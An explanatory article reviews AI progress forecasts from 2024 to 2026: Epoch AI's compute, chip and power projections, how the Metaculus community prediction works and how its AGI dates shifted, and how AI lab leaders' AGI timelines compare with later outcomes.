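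In December, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever added an argument about data. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, Sutskever predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. Computing also quotes Sutskever as saying that the data has run out, but the transcript in *Pre training Is Dead* has a weaker claim: "we've achieved peak data, and there will be no more." A press report reposted by Low (2024) supports the weaker claim, since it adds that Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further. On that reading, the talk hardly conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate, in which the web also grows much more slowly than training datasets.

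The claim about shrinking gains is more damaging, and two models that OpenAI released in 2025 seemed to support it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February, was widely seen as disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP, but OpenAI pretrained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

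Defenders of scaling replied that this was a pause with two temporary causes. The first was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. The company also needed chips for experiments and for its users. The second cause was that training existing models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and would become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning were used up.

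These replies explain well why OpenAI did not build a larger GPT-5, but they explain less well why GPT-4.5 disappointed. Still, AI progress as a whole sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The predicted stall didn't happen, though the analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-4 is weaker than it was because pretraining alone no longer drives the gains.

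### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The report again found that growth could continue to 2030, and it named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

Training compute has stayed on trend, as far as outsiders can measure. Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown about 5x a year since 2020 for the largest language models, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from August 2024 would have reached a little under 2 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, so xAI was well ahead of the trend.

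The same trend implies about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No run of that size appears among Epoch AI's published estimates, but companies disclose little about their newest models. They do have the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, an Amazon data center in Indiana that Anthropic uses, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. At the speed and utilization assumed in the 2024 report, that hardware could finish such a run in under six weeks. You's estimate, in the Transformer article, that no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would appear until 2027 may therefore be too late.

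Data center construction is ahead of the 2024 power projections. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November, at about 1,037 MW before cooling, and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, second at about 946 MW. New Carlisle has reached the bottom of the 1 to 5 GW range projected for a single campus by 2030, about four years early, although a training run needing 6 GW would still require about five such sites.

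In later work with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, which puts its earlier estimate of 6 GW near the low end. It also found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, whereas its 2024 supply estimate assumed that a company would give 80% of its power to one run. If training gets only a third, the best-supplied company would have about 3.3 GW for it out of the 30 GW projected for AI, rather than the 8 GW estimated in 2024. A company could postpone other work during a large run, and the total for AI will probably exceed 30 GW, but the seemingly comfortable 8 GW depends on both.

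Splitting a training run between sites now looks less speculative. Companies have trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

**Chips.** In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI had assumed that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and their speed by about 44% a year, which together imply growth of 1.9x to 2.9x. The actual rate is in the upper half of that range.

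Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A single training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would occupy all of them for about five months. But the world's stock tripled that year, and if sales keep growing 2.5x annually, it will pass the required 100 million during 2027. The report was right that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would be bottlenecks; Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists both as what held back chip production in 2025. Supply has still grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as many as the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 in all of 2024.

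### Why growth may slow after about 2028

The leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the supply of AI chips, which can't last. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

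Production could speed up, but spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. To sustain fourfold growth after the companies run out of room, that spending would have to more than double every year. You thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Funding is already tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

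Training time is another source of growth that will run out. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, it makes more sense to wait for better chips and methods. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8x a year to about 3.4x unless companies added chips even faster.

Such a slowdown would affect the 2030s more than the 2030 forecast. If the largest run in December 2026 is on trend at 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, growing fourfold a year for two years and threefold a year for the next two would bring the largest run to about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, close to the original figure. If it only doubles in each of the last two years, the result is about 8 × 10^28. You expects no sudden "wall" in either case, because the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed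 flat, and companies can go on improving models with the compute they have.

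## Metaculus forecasts and lab leaders' statements during 2024

Metaculus users build a track record from the scores they earn as questions resolve. They have no money at stake because Metaculus is not a prediction market, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Scores are a good incentive for a question about next month's election, but the general AI question can stay open until the end of 2199, so a forecaster may wait decades for a score. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the people who answer the AI question are unusually interested in AI, which probably makes the forecast earlier than a broader group's would be.

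### How the community prediction works

On a date question, each user enters a probability curve, and the community prediction is a weighted average of everyone's latest curve. Metaculus numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest ($N$) and gives forecast $n$ a weight of

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

On a question with 1,900 forecasts, the newest forecast counts about twice as much as the one 60 places behind it, and the newest 60 together account for half the total weight.

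The weighting keeps a popular question from getting stuck on the opinions of people who forecast once and never came back. But it also lets a few dozen people move the median date by years. Metaculus leaves bots out of the calculation by default.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also maintained a second aggregate forecast that gave more weight to users with better track records. It was hardly more accurate. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction.

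### The dates from 2024 to 2026

Copies of the question pages are the best evidence of what the forecast was at a given time. For months without a copy, the table uses dates from 80,000 Hours, Longterm Wiki and two versions of the online explainer *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* One more date comes from a recollection a year later in Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode.

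| When | General AI | Weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2031 | 2027 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
| December 2024 | 2031 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Turn of 2024/25 | July 2031 | 11 December 2026 | Wiblin (general), Metaculus (weakly general) |
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | 14 October 2026 | Metaculus (general), Metaculus (weakly general) |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2027 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
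| October 2025 | May 2033 | | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | | Wiblin |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 23 June 2028 | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | Metaculus |

Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved little during 2024. ARK Invest's chart showed AGI eight years away in January, or around 2032, and by December the median was 2031. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the forecast date for weakly general AI was January 2026. That date was later throughout 2024.

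Sources disagree about the date Metaculus forecast for general AI at the end of 2024. 80,000 Hours and Wiblin both put it in 2031, but the copy from February 2025 gives April 2030. Both could be right if the forecast moved by more than a year in the first weeks of 2025. The 80,000 Hours article doesn't settle this, because its graph caption puts AGI five years away, which fits 2030 better than 2031.

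### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December. o3 impressed people with results such as its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models, including o1, had solved almost none. News outlets were reporting at the time that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains, so reasoning models looked like a second way to make progress.

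Wiblin credits o1 and o3 with a wave of shorter timeline forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025. The effect on Metaculus was modest. Around the turn of the year, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved two months earlier, and the date for general AI moved about 15 months earlier at most, if the 2031 readings are right. The series has no readings between June and December 2024, so the effect of o1 can't be separated from that of o3. Wiblin thinks the excitement somewhat overstated what people actually believed.

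### Out to 2033 and back

By July 2025 the forecast date for general AI was 2033, about three years later than in February. Wiblin gives mostly technical reasons for the change. AI companies had trained the reasoning models on easily checked problems in mathematics and programming, and many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight or organizing an event, but it mostly didn't.

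The gains also looked hard to repeat. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of them to giving models longer to think, which costs money every time someone asks a question. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was affordable, but the world didn't have enough chips to increase it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. More reinforcement learning was expensive too, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn from them only whether its final answer was right. Wiblin cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that this kind of training might use compute a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

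Progress had not slowed, though. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, measured programming tasks by how long they take a person, and looked at the length that models could complete with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, with models handling eight-hour tasks by August. Forecast dates can move later even while progress speeds up, if people had expected it to speed up more.

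Wiblin places the swing in the second half of 2025. Public disappointment with GPT-5 can explain only the last few months of the delay, from 2033 to November 2033, because the Metaculus date had already reached 2033 in July and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August.

Wiblin took back much of this explanation in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave it to work on substantial projects unsupervised. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, and more training had just made errors rarer. The worry about thinking time had also weakened. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that AI's cost for a software task had stayed at about 3% of a person's, because models used more thinking time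 mainly on bigger tasks.

Wiblin's own estimate for AGI moved about a year earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) made a similar change in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI was still February 2033 in June 2026, half a year after the programmers changed their minds. It then moved more than two years earlier within about four months. The copies of the forecast are too far apart in time to tie that jump to a particular model. Some of it may come from new participants. The number of forecasters on the weakly general AI question rose from roughly 1,700 to 1,800 over the same period, and if the newest 100 forecasts all came from newcomers, they would hold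 about 70% of the weight.

The December 2026 forecast of April 2030 is more aggressive than the February 2025 forecast, although the dates are similar. The February 2025 curve gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive by 10 October 2026. Someone who had believed that curve, and had since learned only that general AI didn't arrive by then, would now put the median halfway through the remaining 75%, where the old curve reaches 62.5%, at around 2033 or 2034. Forecasters have therefore moved about three or four years earlier than the passage of time alone would justify.

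The weakly general question was still unresolved in the latest copy, which dates from between July and October 2026 and shows a median of 3 September 2027. At the turn of 2024/25, forecasters had given it an even chance of resolving by 11 December 2026. The delay may reflect the question's criteria as much as the progress of AI, since no developer has much reason to prepare a model for a chatbot prize and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, as the question requires.

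### What company leaders said in 2024

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the essay "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", he wrote, adding that it might take longer. He did not define superintelligence in the essay. Two thousand days from then is March 2030 and three thousand is December 2032, although "a few" could mean more. The essay did not clearly mark a shift in his timeline, because in May 2023 he and two colleagues had called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In November 2024 an interviewer asked Altman what was exciting about 2025, and he answered "AGI". Some headlines presented this as a forecast, though he gave no probability or definition.

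**Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, was much more specific in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay. Amodei avoids the term AGI and describes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work through a computer on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. It "could come as early as 2026", though Amodei also saw ways it could take much longer. In August 2023, Amodei had said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. The 2024 forecast sets a higher bar because the system would have to do original science as well as talk well, though critics treat it as the 2023 forecast pushed back.

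**Demis Hassabis**, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2024 that AGI-like systems within the next decade would not be surprising. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He had given a similar estimate in May 2023, when he said AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade.

**Elon Musk**, who runs xAI, gave the earliest date. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In an interview a month later, he said the first could take up to two years. He had also pointed to 2025 in 2020, when he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. No such system existed at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he predicted one for the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

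**Jensen Huang**, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at Stanford in March 2024 that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI means doing well on every exam people can set. He thought it harder to say under other definitions, because scientists don't agree on how the mind works. He had also said five years in November 2023.

Of the lab leaders, **Yann LeCun**, then Meta's chief AI scientist, changed his statements the most during 2024. In March he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In October he said it would take "several years if not a decade", and that this did not conflict with Altman's figure of a few thousand days. He thought it could also take much longer, and he ruled out the next year or two. The larger disagreement was about method, as LeCun thought that language models would never reach human level and that AI would need to learn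 how the physical world works.

In the statements that made news in 2024, lab leaders mostly repeated AGI dates they had already given. Their language changed more in January 2025, after OpenAI announced o3. Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI, and according to Wiblin, Hassabis put AGI three to five years away.

### Are the leaders worth listening to?

All of them had an interest in promoting their views. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round nine days after "The Intelligence Age" appeared, xAI raised $6 billion two months after Musk's March forecast, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company competing in AI. The case for LeCun's own research depends on language models falling short. There is also a selection effect, because people who think AGI is many decades away rarely start companies to build it. Most of these leaders would therefore probably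 have named early dates whatever the evidence showed.

On the other side, company heads see models months before anyone else. They may also be less prone to hype than critics assume. Some critics argued in 2025 that the companies' revenue projections were far too modest for firms expecting AGI within two years. Anthropic, for example, had projected at most $34.5 billion for 2027, but according to Wiblin, its revenue was already running at $47 billion a year in May 2026.

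Two attempts to score the lab leaders' predictions reach opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. Three of the four came from company heads: Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Amodei on AI writing 90% of code in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample.

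In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The Ledger grades forecasts against a deadline, while Todd asks how far off they were, so their verdicts conflict less than they appear to. For example, in March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By mid-2026, about 15 months later, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic is surely ahead of most companies. The forecast clearly missed, but dismissing it as hype would have been further from the truth.

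Todd's record covers only 18 months, so it is better evidence about the next year than about AGI. The verdict also suits Todd's own position, since Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. 80,000 Hours, which published that argument, reached a similar view of the leaders. It expects progress to be slower than they say, though perhaps by only a few years.

### Their latest statements

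In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that "AGI has arrived", two and a half years into his five-year timeline. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. The evidence it collects is impressive but narrow. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

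Models have done worse at running businesses and completing long projects. Wiblin describes an AI system that manages a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a benchmark of month-long office projects, the best model available in July 2026 completed everything required only about 3% of the time.

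The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". That means late 2028 to late 2029, compared with 2028 to 2030 in the January 2025 statement, so his forecast has not moved later. Nobody has tested Todd's rule over such a long period, but if it held, two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035.

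Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given the most consistent forecasts. In October 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. This is a far lower bar than Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners, and it doesn't include the model car task that Metaculus requires.
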